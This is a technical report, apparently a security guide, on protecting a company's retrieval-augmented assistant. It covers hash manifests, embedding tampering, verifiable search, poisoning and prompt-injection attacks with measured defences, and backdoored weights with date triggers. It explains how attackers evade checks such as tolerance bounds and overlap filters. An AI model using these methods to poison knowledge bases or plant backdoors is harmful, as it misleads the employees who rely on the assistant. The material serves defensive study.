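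The hash of a whole document can't be used to check a passage cut from it, so the indexing program has to produce a chunk manifest when it splits the documents, and the company has to sign this as well as the document manifest. Each entry should contain the chunk's ID, the hash of its text, and the name, version ID and hash of the source document. If an employee asks how to restart a machine and the retriever returns a chunk of the machine's manual, the prompt program can then hash the chunk's text and compare the result with the approved hash in the chunk manifest.

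The text comes from the chunk store, which may be part of the vector database or separate from it. If someone edits the text there, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. The manifest has to link each hash to one chunk ID. If the program only checked that a hash appeared somewhere in the manifest, an attacker could replace the restart procedure with the approved procedure for a different machine undetected.

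The retriever selects chunks by their embeddings in the vector index. An attacker who changes only a chunk's embedding leaves the text intact, so the text's hash still matches. The altered embedding can make the retriever return the chunk for unrelated questions, or keep it from returning a safety warning. Detecting this requires the manifest to also include a hash of the embedding and the version of the model that computed it.

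To connect the chunk with its source, the company checks the manual against the document manifest, splits the manual again with the same version of the indexing program, and confirms that this produces the same chunk. Doing this once, before signing the chunk manifest, makes sense because fetching and splitting whole documents for every question would delay the answers.

Common vector databases do not keep such records by default. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) reviewed the vendors' documentation for seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant, Weaviate, Milvus and pgvector, and found that none had a built-in way to check the integrity of stored vectors or prove where they came from. The databases accept arbitrary metadata, so the company can store its own hash with each chunk, but anyone who can edit the chunk can probably edit the hash too.

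The survey does not cover managed RAG services, where a provider splits the documents, computes the embeddings and runs the search. A company that uses one should find out whether the service returns the version of each chunk's source and the chunk's exact text, which the company needs to compute a hash.

Checking the hashes takes little computation. A processor that hashes 500 MB a second can hash five 2,000-byte chunks in 20 microseconds. At ten answers a second, that is 0.02% of one core's time. If each of the million documents yields 50 chunks, the hashes of all 50 million chunks occupy 1.6 GB. This fits in an ordinary server's memory, so the program doesn't have to fetch the expected hashes over a network. A smaller device could store only the signed root of a Merkle tree and receive an 832-byte proof with each chunk.

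*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a filter on an assistant for UK building regulations. The filter withheld every chunk whose document was missing from a manifest of official files. With five poisoned passages per question and no defence, the assistant gave the attacker's value in 33 of 150 answers. In the main configuration, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data, but a variant that used the system's knowledge graph differently lost 32 percentage points.

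The filter also missed poisoned wording in text generated by LightRAG, the software He used. LightRAG automatically builds a graph of the things mentioned in the documents and writes short descriptions of them and their relationships. These descriptions have no record of their source, and the poisoned wording in them reached the model even though the filter had withheld the poisoned chunks. A company with a similar system would have to check everything that enters the prompt, including summaries and graph descriptions.

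### Embeddings that do not match their text

A person can't tell which text an embedding represents by looking at its thousand numbers. The only way to check is to run the text through the same embedding model again and compare the results, which are rarely identical. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the processor and on how many texts it handles at once.

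Wanger's proposed scheme, VectorPin, gives each embedding a signature that covers the vector, a hash of the source text and the name of the model. Anyone with the public key can then detect a later change without recomputing the embedding. But someone who controls the indexing program or has the private key can sign any vector together with any text.

In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured how much damage such a signer could do. Their company, securagen.ai, develops commercial software in this area, but they have published their code and data. They studied the obvious remedy, which is for the checker to recompute each embedding and accept the stored one if the angle between the two is within a tolerance α.

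An attacker can use up the whole tolerance. For a given question, let θ_g be the angle between the question's embedding and that of the right chunk, and θ_c the angle to the nearest other chunk. The attacker rotates the other chunk's vector towards the question by α, which puts it in first place if

θ_c − θ_g < α.

The difference on the left is the question's margin. An attacker could therefore hijack any question whose margin is below α, and the company can calculate the share of such questions from its own index and a sample of past questions.

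The margins were small. On a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, the median margin was 5.2° with one embedding model and 7.4° with another. A tolerance of 2.6° exposed 25% and 17%, respectively, of the questions for which the right passage had originally come first. Some devices run embedding models in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less exact. Accepting 99.9% of genuine 8-bit results required a tolerance of 25.3°, which exposed at least 98% of the questions.

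These shares assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question. They also count an attack as successful whenever the right chunk loses first place, which matters less for an assistant that reads five chunks, since the right one may still be among them. To measure the effect on answers, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a note saying that the requested information was unavailable and tailored its vector to each of 100 questions. With the 25.3° tolerance, the note reached the model for 94% of the questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With the 2.6° tolerance, it reached the model for only 2%, and 74% of the answers were correct.

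The safest course is to discard any embeddings that arrive with the text and compute new ones. A laptop's graphics processor embedded 57,638 documents in 106 seconds with a small model and 5,000 documents in 462 seconds with a larger one. At those rates, the company's 50 million chunks would take about 26 hours with the small model and 53 days with the larger one, so the larger model would need much more hardware. The company needs to do this only when it builds the index. It could also recompute five embeddings for each question, but at the larger model's rate that would add almost half a second to every answer.

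Many databases store vectors in compressed form, which makes a tolerance even less useful. One common method, product quantisation, cuts a vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a codebook. The resulting error can reach 40°, so the tolerance has to allow for it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered 60 vectors in an index compressed this way. All 60 passed the tolerance check, and 15 of them put the attacker's document first.

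The checker makes its own embedding of the text, compresses it with a trusted codebook and compares the resulting codes with the stored ones. The codes are coarse, so most rounding differences don't change them. If the checker's own value lies almost exactly between two codes, the checker accepts either code and then overwrites the stored one with its own. This method caught all 60 altered vectors and accepted every genuine vector in the samples, on three types of hardware. The codebook must not come from the party whose vectors the company is checking.

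### Data without an approved version

An assistant that reads live web pages has no approved version to compare them with. A hash from last week is a poor substitute, because pages often change for harmless reasons, as the web images studied by Carlini and colleagues did. The company can save a copy and a hash of each page the assistant reads, so that an investigator can later see what the model read, though this does not validate the page. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs.

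Outputs from other software, such as a stock level from the warehouse system, are new each time. The warehouse system can sign its reply together with the request and the time, so that nobody can alter the reply on the way or pass off an old reply as a current one. OWASP also recommends checking at runtime that a tool's replies have the agreed format. Neither check would catch a stock level that is wrong in the warehouse database.

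When an employee uploads a file and asks the model about it, a hash can confirm that the model received the file unchanged, but nobody at the company has approved its contents. The company can limit the damage by using the file only in that employee's conversation and keeping it out of the knowledge base until someone has reviewed it.

Some assistants also write notes to themselves for use in later conversations. *MemMark* (2026) describes a log for these memories in which the system hashes the details of each decision, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root for each session. An auditor can check that a surviving record has not changed, but cannot tell whether it was true when the assistant wrote it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that users and auditors should be able to see what a system has stored, why,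 and when the memory expires.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, is easier to protect because somebody wrote and approved it. OWASP advises comparing an agent's system prompt and configuration with their approved versions while the agent is running. The company can do this with the same kind of hash check it uses for chunks.

### Updates, and changes after the check

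If a colleague corrects the spending limit in the travel policy, the new chunk's hash will not match the manifest, just as if an attacker had changed it. An assistant that simply rejects the new chunk may keep quoting the old limit from another document or find no answer.

He tested this by leaving a genuine amendment to the building regulations out of the manifest. Accuracy did not fall measurably, but only because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions, as it did in 14 of the 16 cases He could measure. A company that blocked this route to keep out poisoned text would also block genuine amendments missing from the manifest.

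It is better to prepare updates separately. The indexing program processes the corrected policy, an authorised person approves it, and the company switches to the new index and the new manifest together. Until then, the assistant uses the previous approved version. Each manifest also needs a version number that only increases, and the prompt program should reject any manifest older than the current one. Otherwise, an attacker could restore last year's payment details along with their original signature, which would still be valid.

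Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested rules like these on signed packages of documents. Their checker examined signatures, hashes and version order, and required several editors to sign any replacement or deletion. It rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update, such as attempts to evade these rules. It could not do the same for false content, and a content filter they added held back a harmless new passage.

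Data can change between the check and its use, as in a training run. The program that builds the prompt should therefore hash the text in its own memory and pass on those same bytes, without fetching the chunk again. If another program shortens or summarises the chunk after the check, the model reads text that has no approved hash. A cache that checks chunks only when it loads them, then supplies them for hours, makes the gap between check and use longer.

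### Proving that the search was correct

Matching hashes show that the five retrieved chunks are approved, but the retriever may have left out a more relevant one. If an outside provider runs the search, it could stop early to save money or deliberately leave out a document. Researchers have developed ways for customers to check the search itself, though this is still a small field. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks on RAG and only four mainly about protecting the knowledge base, recording provenance or tracing harmful passages.

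In one approach, the data owner builds the index, computes a Merkle tree over it and signs the root. The provider returns the search results with evidence of every entry it examined, and the customer's software repeats the search on that evidence. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the simplest form of this approach required 77.6 MB of data for one query, almost all of it raw vectors.

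The VIDA system replaces most of the vectors with short cryptographic commitments and a combined proof that the provider calculated the distances correctly. With compressed vectors, it took 519 milliseconds to answer a query for 400 results. An earlier method took 1,506 milliseconds with compression and 6,109 without it. For 25 results, VIDA took about half as long as for 400, or roughly 260 milliseconds. An employee might not notice that delay, but it is about 13,000 times as long as hashing five chunks takes. Building the index also took more than five times as long.

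V3DB (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produces a proof only when somebody challenges a search result. The provider publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to each version of the index. If challenged, it computes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the index, that the search followed the published procedure on that version. Checking a proof takes about 6 to 11 milliseconds, but producing one for a million vectors of 128 numbers each took 6.4 seconds on a server with 256 cores, or 29 seconds with more accurate search settings. With vectors of 960 numbers, these times rose to 13 and 264 seconds.

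If each proof takes 6.4 seconds and the system answers ten queries a second, proving every search would keep 64 such servers busy. Proving one search in 1,000 would take one server about an hour and a half a day, which is reasonable for an audit. Zhou and colleagues report that another system, zkRAG, takes about 26 seconds to produce a proof for each query.

The provider could instead run the search in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to alter. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the program it has loaded, and the customer compares it with the hash of the approved program. The company could protect its indexing program in the same way and have it sign the chunk manifest. The indexing program would still have to check the documents it reads, because its own hash does not cover outside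 data.

Qiu and colleagues point out that this method requires trusting the hardware's manufacturer and the attestation service, and assuming there are no side channels, which leak information indirectly through effects such as timing. The protected environment must also run for every query, even if no one later audits the result. Their experiments do not include a hardware-protected search, so they do not show which approach has lower overhead.

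*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes encrypting both text and embeddings before storage, then verifying and decrypting them at retrieval. This protects against someone who can write to the database but doesn't have the keys.

| Method | What it can detect | Whom users must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chunk manifest | Altered text | Whoever indexes and signs the chunks | 20 microseconds per answer |
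| VectorPin | Embeddings altered after signing | The indexing program and the holder of the key | One signature per embedding |
| Recomputed codes | Embeddings that do not match their text | The checker's own embedding model and the source of the codebook | Embedding every chunk again |
| VIDA | Incorrect search results | The data owner | About 260 milliseconds for 25 results |
| V3DB | Incorrect search results, when challenged | Whoever confirms which version of the index is current | 6 to 264 seconds per proof for a million vectors |
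| Trusted execution environment | A changed search or indexing program | The hardware's manufacturer and the attestation service | Protected execution for every query |

The company has little need for VIDA or V3DB if it runs the search on its own servers. An intruder who controls those servers could probably disable the check. These methods are more useful to a customer who receives results from someone else's database and checks them on a separate machine.

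### When a check fails

The prompt program also needs a rule for chunks that fail the check. Dropping them is simple and keeps altered text away from the model. But it also lets an attacker remove a safety warning by adding a single space to it, because the program will then drop the whole chunk. The assistant may give the restart procedure without the warning, and the employee will have no sign that anything is missing.

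Dropping many chunks also makes the assistant less useful. TrustRAG is a defence that removes suspicious documents after retrieval. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that, on questions the model could answer only from the documents, TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents and accuracy fell from 29% to 6% with no attack under way. TrustRAG groups documents by similarity rather than comparing hashes, so a hash check would not make the same mistakes. However, a hash check could cause a similar loss if the manifest were badly out of date.

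The assistant could instead use the chunk and warn the employee. The assistant then keeps working during a harmless update, but a false account number still reaches the employee, who may pay the invoice anyway. If the chunk contains hidden instructions, the model has already processed them by the time the warning appears. Employees also tend to ignore frequent warnings. Suppose colleagues have edited 1% of the chunks since the last manifest. If edited chunks are retrieved as often as others, about 4.9% of answers will use at least one, producing about 42,000 warnings a day.

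If the assistant refused to answer in those cases, it would turn away the same number of questions. Refusal prevents an altered chunk from influencing the answer, but it lets an attacker deny service with very little effort. If one question in 1,000 concerns the travel policy, an attacker could block 864 answers a day by changing one character in the relevant chunk.

Refusals can also make a defence look better than it is. He tested a different check, which used a language model to compare each answer with the passages it cited. Every configuration with this check brought the attack success rate below the target, but did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The check also cut accuracy on clean data by as much as 74 points. Anyone who evaluates such a defence should ask for its refusal rate and its accuracy without an attack.

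V3DB cannot force a provider to produce a search proof, so a company must also choose whether to accept results without one. Accepting them lets the provider avoid the check by withholding proofs, while rejecting them lets the provider shut down the assistant. Similarly, if the prompt program skips its check whenever it cannot load the manifest, an attacker can bypass the check by blocking access to that file.

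For most documents, the best response is to replace the failed chunk with the last approved copy, which the company should store where people who edit the knowledge base cannot change it. If the assistant dropped failed chunks instead, an attacker could remove a warning by adding a space to it, since that would make it fail the check. The approved copy may be out of date, so the assistant should give its date and alert the person responsible for the document. For payment details and safety procedures, where an old version could do real harm, the assistant should withhold that part of the answer and refer the employee to a colleague who can confirm it.

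## Detecting false or hostile content among retrieved documents

Hash checks do not help with a false passage that somebody approved, or with a live web page that has no approved version. In these cases the assistant can judge a passage only by its content, in the short time between retrieving it and answering. A false passage states something untrue, such as a wrong account number. A hostile passage contains instructions addressed to the model, an attack researchers call prompt injection. Some defences work against both because both arrive among the retrieved passages.

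### Five false texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make a language model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question by adding a few texts to the knowledge base. The attacker cannot read the other documents or query the model, and in the harder version also knows nothing about the retriever. The retriever must select each added text for the chosen question, and the text must lead the model to give the false answer.

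The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from more than one document. For each question, they added five false texts to the knowledge base, and the retriever supplied five passages. With Google's PaLM 2, the harder version of the attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS-MARCO questions, and it succeeded about as often with GPT-4.

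These rates are so high partly because the attacker supplied as many texts as the retriever returned. In the Natural Questions test, about 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. But the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions when there were 50 passages per question and only about a tenth of them were false.

General quality monitoring would probably miss an attack like this. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved false texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. At five texts per question, the company's 250 contaminated documents could control the assistant's answers to 50 questions without affecting its other answers.

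Newer models resist the attack somewhat better. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) repeated it with one false document per question and five retrieved passages, using only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's text succeeded 68% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model, 55% against GPT-5.2 and 46% against GPT-5.5.

Both studies count an attack as successful if the response contains the false answer. Zou and colleagues had people check a sample of their results and found similar success rates. However, the measure also counts responses that mention the false answer only to reject it, so the figures could be too high for newer models, which may be more likely to point out a conflict.

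### Passages written to match the question

An attacker has to write text that the retriever will match to a particular question, and this can leave traces. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question before the search, so that texts aimed at the original wording would match less well. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, because a retriever that compares meanings treats both wordings as nearly the same question. A perplexity filter could not catch most of the false texts without also flagging many sound ones, because a language model had written the false claims in fluent prose. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each false text was worded differently.

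TRIS, a filter that sits between the retriever and the model, combines three checks. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe them as follows:

1. The clustering check computes new embeddings for the retrieved passages with a different embedding model, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps only the largest.
2. The overlap check compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and drops the passage if they are nearly the same.
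3. The consistency check has a language model answer the question from memory, then compare each passage with that answer. It drops passages that strongly contradict the answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

By default, the consistency check runs only when the other two checks disagree. The researchers tested this on 100 questions from each collection, with five false texts per question, 50 retrieved passages and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model.

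| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack without a defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Correct answers with neither attack nor defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |

TRIS added about 12 milliseconds per question, which an employee would not notice. The last two rows suggest that it discards some useful evidence, especially on HotpotQA. But the rows differ in both the attack and the defence, so they do not show how many correct answers TRIS would lose when there is no attack.

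The overlap check provided nearly all of the protection, and by itself cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. It is also the easiest check to evade. When the attacker paraphrased the part of the text that matched the question, the retriever still found almost every false text, but the overlap check removed almost none of them. The attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions, despite the clustering check.

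Running the consistency check on every question reduced the 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, and few employees would wait that long to look up their hotel allowance. At ten questions a second, the company would have at least 160 checks running at any moment.

The company would also have to retrieve more passages before using TRIS. With five retrieved passages, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time even with the filter on, because the clustering check is unreliable on so few passages. With ten or more, the rate fell to 3% or 4%. The assistant could retrieve 20 passages, filter them and give the model the best five that remain.

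### Answer words that recur across documents

PoisonedRAG's five texts all support the same false answer, so the words of that answer recur. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, searches for this repetition. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's readiness to answer:

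influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖₂,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i, x is the whole passage, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ shows how much the probability of that phrase would change if the token's embedding changed slightly.

In the first phase, TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in enough passages. In the second phase, it replaces y with each of these phrases in turn and repeats the calculation, taking the three most influential tokens from each passage. If the same token recurs in enough passages, TRACE raises an alarm. For a question about a supplier's bank details, the recurring phrase might be the thief's account number, and the security team would then know what the attacker wanted.

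Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six open models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, using PoisonedRAG's questions with five false texts and five retrieved passages. The most sensitive setting detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly every test, and the strictest had a false positive rate of 7.7%, but no setting achieved both. A compromise setting detected 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of questions that nobody had attacked, averaged over three of the models. At the company's 864,000 questions a day, 13% would mean about 114,000 alarms, almost all of them false because attacks are rare. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE to choose which questions to examine further, and advise against letting it block answers by itself.

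The calculation took a little over one second per question with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, and about nine seconds with Qwen-3.5-4B. It requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an online service cannot run it on that model. TRACE does not remove passages or change answers, so its effect on the attack success rate depends on what the assistant does after an alarm, for example whether it refuses to answer.

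TRACE is most likely to raise a false alarm when the evidence for an answer is good. In about 40% of the false alarms in the compromise setting, it picked out the correct answer because several sound passages had agreed on it. The researchers then collected 17 questions for which at least three sound passages directly supported the right answer. The false positive rate on these was 39%, three times the usual rate.

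### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question several times, each time from a single passage. The method then combines the answers, using agreement among them as a reason to accept an answer. A false or hostile passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. This protects against hostile instructions as well as false facts, because the model never reads a hostile passage alongside the others.

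For multiple-choice questions, each answer counts as a vote. Answers to an employee's question about the hotel spending limit can also be counted as votes if every answer is an amount. Suppose the limit is $150 a night, an attacker wants the assistant to answer $250, and the retriever returns five passages.

If one passage is false and the other four state the limit correctly, the vote is 4 to 1 for $150, and the assistant gives the right answer. If three are false, the vote is 3 to 2 for $250. The program still counts correctly, but the assistant gives the attacker's answer with what looks like good support.

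Xiang and colleagues derive a guarantee from this kind of count. Let k be the number of passages and k′ the number that are false. Take only the k − k′ sound passages and subtract the votes for the second most popular answer from the votes for the most popular one. If

lead > k′,

the false passages cannot change the result, because they can add at most k′ votes to any other answer. With one false passage, the four sound ones give $150 a lead of 4, which is more than 1. With three false passages, the lead is 2, which is less than 3, so there is no guarantee.

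The guarantee holds for any wording of the false passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Tests of a filter such as TRIS measure only how well it handles the attacks the testers tried.

The company can be unsafe even when fewer than half of the passages are false, because many retrieved passages do not contain the answer and so do not count in the vote.

| Five retrieved passages | Votes for $150 | Votes for $250 | Result |
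|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 1 false | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 correct, 3 false | 2 | 3 | False |
| 1 correct, 3 without an answer, 1 false | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 1 correct, 2 without an answer, 2 false | 1 | 2 | False |

In the last row, two false passages out of five are enough. Passages that state the right answer have to outnumber the false ones, and accurate passages about other subjects do not count.

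Most questions do not have a fixed list of answers, and a program cannot easily tell that "$150" and "up to 150 dollars a night" are the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without showing it the passages again. For longer answers, a second version works token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns given each passage, and it normally picks the token with the highest total.

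The main tests used ten passages from Google Search, one of them false. On RealtimeQA, another set of factual questions, Mistral-7B with the keyword version answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, the answer was guaranteed to be correct whatever an attacker put in one passage. The keyword version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 15% and prompt injection's from 66% to 15%. The token-by-token version cut them further, to 11% and 5%, but its accuracy without an attack was 7 percentage points lower.

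RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. In the slowest case, the time per question rose from 0.46 to 1.68 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 processor. If each processor handled one question at a time, the company would need 17 processors instead of five to answer ten questions a second.

The company could also lose the protection through a keyword threshold that is easy to overlook. In the tests on short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers to be kept, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. With ten answers, the threshold is two, so a keyword from a single false passage is discarded. With five, it is one, so every keyword is kept, including the attacker's. An assistant that retrieves five passages therefore needs a higher threshold than the paper's.

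Answering from each document separately is poorly suited to questions that require facts from two documents, such as whether a hotel's price is within the limit for its city. RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, but then one false passage can corrupt the whole group's answer. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, 5% of the answers under attack were correct. In a smaller test with a better threshold, 67% were correct and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. The original setting also did much better in the smaller test, and they could not explain why, so the 5% figure is weak evidence against the method.

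### Attacks that need one document

An attacker who adds only one document can avoid the repetition that TRACE detects. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that uses only one false text per question but still outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's own tests. The one-text limit is realistic for someone who can edit a single page of a company wiki.

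Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks of this kind on eight models. In each, the attacker knows the question and its correct answer and can add one document, but cannot see or query any other part of the system. PoisonedRAG's document simply states the false answer, while AuthChain's attributes it to invented experts or institutions. CorruptRAG's document presents the correct answer as out of date. The document in DenialRAG, their own attack, mentions the correct answer and disputes it. The fifth attack is a prompt injection.

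The most effective attack depended on the model. On Natural Questions, DenialRAG succeeded 89% of the time with Mistral-7B but only 44% with GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG succeeded 77% of the time with Mistral-7B and 76% with GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a direct contradiction against its own knowledge, but has more trouble with a claim that the fact has changed. On HotpotQA, CorruptRAG misled GPT-5.5 on 91% of questions.

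They also tested five defences: RobustRAG; rewording the question; InstructRAG, which tells the model to be sceptical of what it reads; TrustRAG, which removes suspicious passages; and AstuteRAG, which asks the model to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. The table below gives the attack success rates for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions.

| Attack | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
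|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one document | 55% | 50% | 14% | 50% | 21% | 9% |
| AuthChain | 60% | 56% | 13% | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG | 82% | 79% | 20% | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| DenialRAG | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| Prompt injection | 92% | 98% | 16% | 76% | 16% | 9% |

AstuteRAG's results depend on the model. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, it reduced CorruptRAG's success rate only from 83% to 66%. It also needs the model to have reliable knowledge of its own. A strong model often has this for public trivia, but no outside model has it for facts such as which bank account the company's supplier uses. On questions like that, AstuteRAG would have little to compare the false passage with, so it would probably protect the company much less than the table suggests.

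RobustRAG compares the passages with each other, so it does not have this weakness. With GPT-5.2, attacks still succeeded 15% to 21% of the time on Natural Questions and 32% to 37% of the time on HotpotQA. A likely reason for the difference is that few single passages answer a HotpotQA question completely, so there are few correct answers to compare with the false one. The table does not show refusals, so the company would need to measure correct answers on its own documents before choosing a defence.

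### Many documents that each say little

An attacker can also spread a false claim across several documents. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) describe an attack that uses five documents per question, each mostly harmless and plausible by itself. One might emphasize a genuine detail in a misleading way, while another treats the false claim as background. The model reaches the false answer by combining the documents.

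The researchers tested 108 combinations of two question collections, three types of retriever, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements and two language models. They used regression to estimate how each choice affected the attack success rate with the others held constant. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points, because more of the attacker's documents then reached the model together.

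Pereira and colleagues never retrieved more passages than the attacker had added documents, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the one for PoisonedRAG, where retrieving more passages helped the defender. If they had retrieved 50, sound passages might have diluted the weak hints too. For an assistant that retrieves five passages, the two studies suggest that increasing the number from two to five may help the attacker, while retrieving far more passages than there are false documents should help the company.

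Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points. If the attacker contaminated the second copy too, the rate rose by 11.0 points, leaving it 2.6 points higher than with one contaminated database. A backup that automatically copies every new document would therefore give no protection.

The evidence that these documents are hard to detect is weaker. Pereira and colleagues scored each sentence with their own formula, which classified most of the text as normal. But the formula gives 45 of its 100 points for stating the false answer outright, which the attack is designed to do as little as possible, so low scores were to be expected. They did not test the attack against a published defence.

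TRACE would probably perform poorly here, because the words of the false answer need not appear in every document. RobustRAG might perform better than it does against more direct attacks. If the model processes each document separately, it never combines the hints, and a document that only hints at $250 may produce no answer. This would need testing before anyone relied on it, and it would not hold if RobustRAG processed the passages in groups.

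### Why agreement is not the same as truth

TRIS's clustering check and RobustRAG both favour what most passages have in common. This is reasonable when sources make their mistakes independently. If five sources are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least three will be right 94% of the time. But if four of them copied the fifth, all five are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Five passages written by one attacker are likewise a single source, even if a method counts each passage separately.

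The company can reduce this problem by using its provenance records to give each origin one vote. Suppose one account uploaded all three false passages, which put the hotel limit at $250, and two colleagues each wrote one of the correct passages, which put it at $150. Counting passages gives $250 a 3 to 2 majority, but counting origins gives $150 a 2 to 1 majority. The method fails if the attacker controls several accounts. It is even weaker on the web, because anyone can set up three sites and honest sites often copy from one another.

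Counting votes helps least when only one document contains the correct answer, which is common in a company. There may be thousands of web pages about the height of Mount Everest, but only one file with a supplier's current bank details. One false document then produces a tie, and two win the vote. Deduplication makes this more likely by removing extra copies, but keeping them would not help much because copies of a file are not independent evidence that its contents are correct.

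The vote can give the wrong answer without any attacker if a fact has just changed. If the company raises the hotel limit from $150 to $200 on Monday, the retriever may return the new policy along with four older documents that mention $150. All five are genuine, but the vote is 4 to 1 for the wrong amount. A filter that removes the minority view would drop the only up-to-date passage.

Checking against the model's own knowledge has a similar problem. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events too recent for their model to know. The consistency check could not assess any of the passages and kept them all, so the other two checks had to remove the false texts. The test did not cover facts that the model remembers in an outdated form. For such facts, the check would have to distinguish genuine updates from documents like CorruptRAG's, which are written to look like updates.

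Comparing the passages cannot distinguish a real change of bank details from a well-written false one. For facts like these, the company should name one authoritative source, such as the payments system, and have the assistant answer from that record or refer the employee to the person who maintains it. If an invoice or email gives a different account number, the company should phone the supplier on a number it already had.

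## Testing a running model for contaminated training

An assistant can give a harmful answer because of what the model learned in training, even when all five passages are sound. To detect this, the company can examine the weights, send the model test questions, or monitor the model while employees use it.

### What a hash of the weights proves

The serving program can hash the model file every time it starts and compare the result with the value the supplier signed. A match shows that the deployed file is the released file. This is practical because a model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 GB, which a processor can hash in 32 seconds at 500 MB a second.

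The company should also hash the tokenizer, the configuration and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that the serving program adds to the model), which can change the model's behaviour without changing the main file. Weights that an engineer converts to another format need a new approved hash, as prepared training files do.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that alters a few weights after training so that the model responds to a trigger. Checking the file's hash will detect this if the attacker changed the file after the supplier published the hash, but not if the attacker altered an open model and published it under a new name with its own hash.

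Customers can't use the hash to check the training data. A supplier who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages can publish a valid hash of the poisoned model, and every customer's check will pass.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose one request in 10,000,000 contains a backdoor's trigger. The probability that n random test prompts include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ,

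which is about 1% for 100,000 prompts. To have a 95% chance, the company would need about 30 million prompts, or 35 days of testing at ten prompts a second. Its employees send 864,000 requests a day, so one of them would set off the backdoor about every 12 days.

The tester also has to notice the backdoor's wrong answer among the model's ordinary errors. If the model normally gets 2% of questions wrong, 100,000 prompts produce about 2,000 ordinary errors and one wrong answer caused by the backdoor.

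Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the trigger appears in ordinary requests. An attacker who plans to type the trigger can choose a string that nobody else would use, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Other triggers become common only after testing. If a model misbehaves only when its prompt gives a date in 2027, tests with 2026 dates will miss the backdoor, but from 1 January 2027 every prompt that gives the current date will trigger it.

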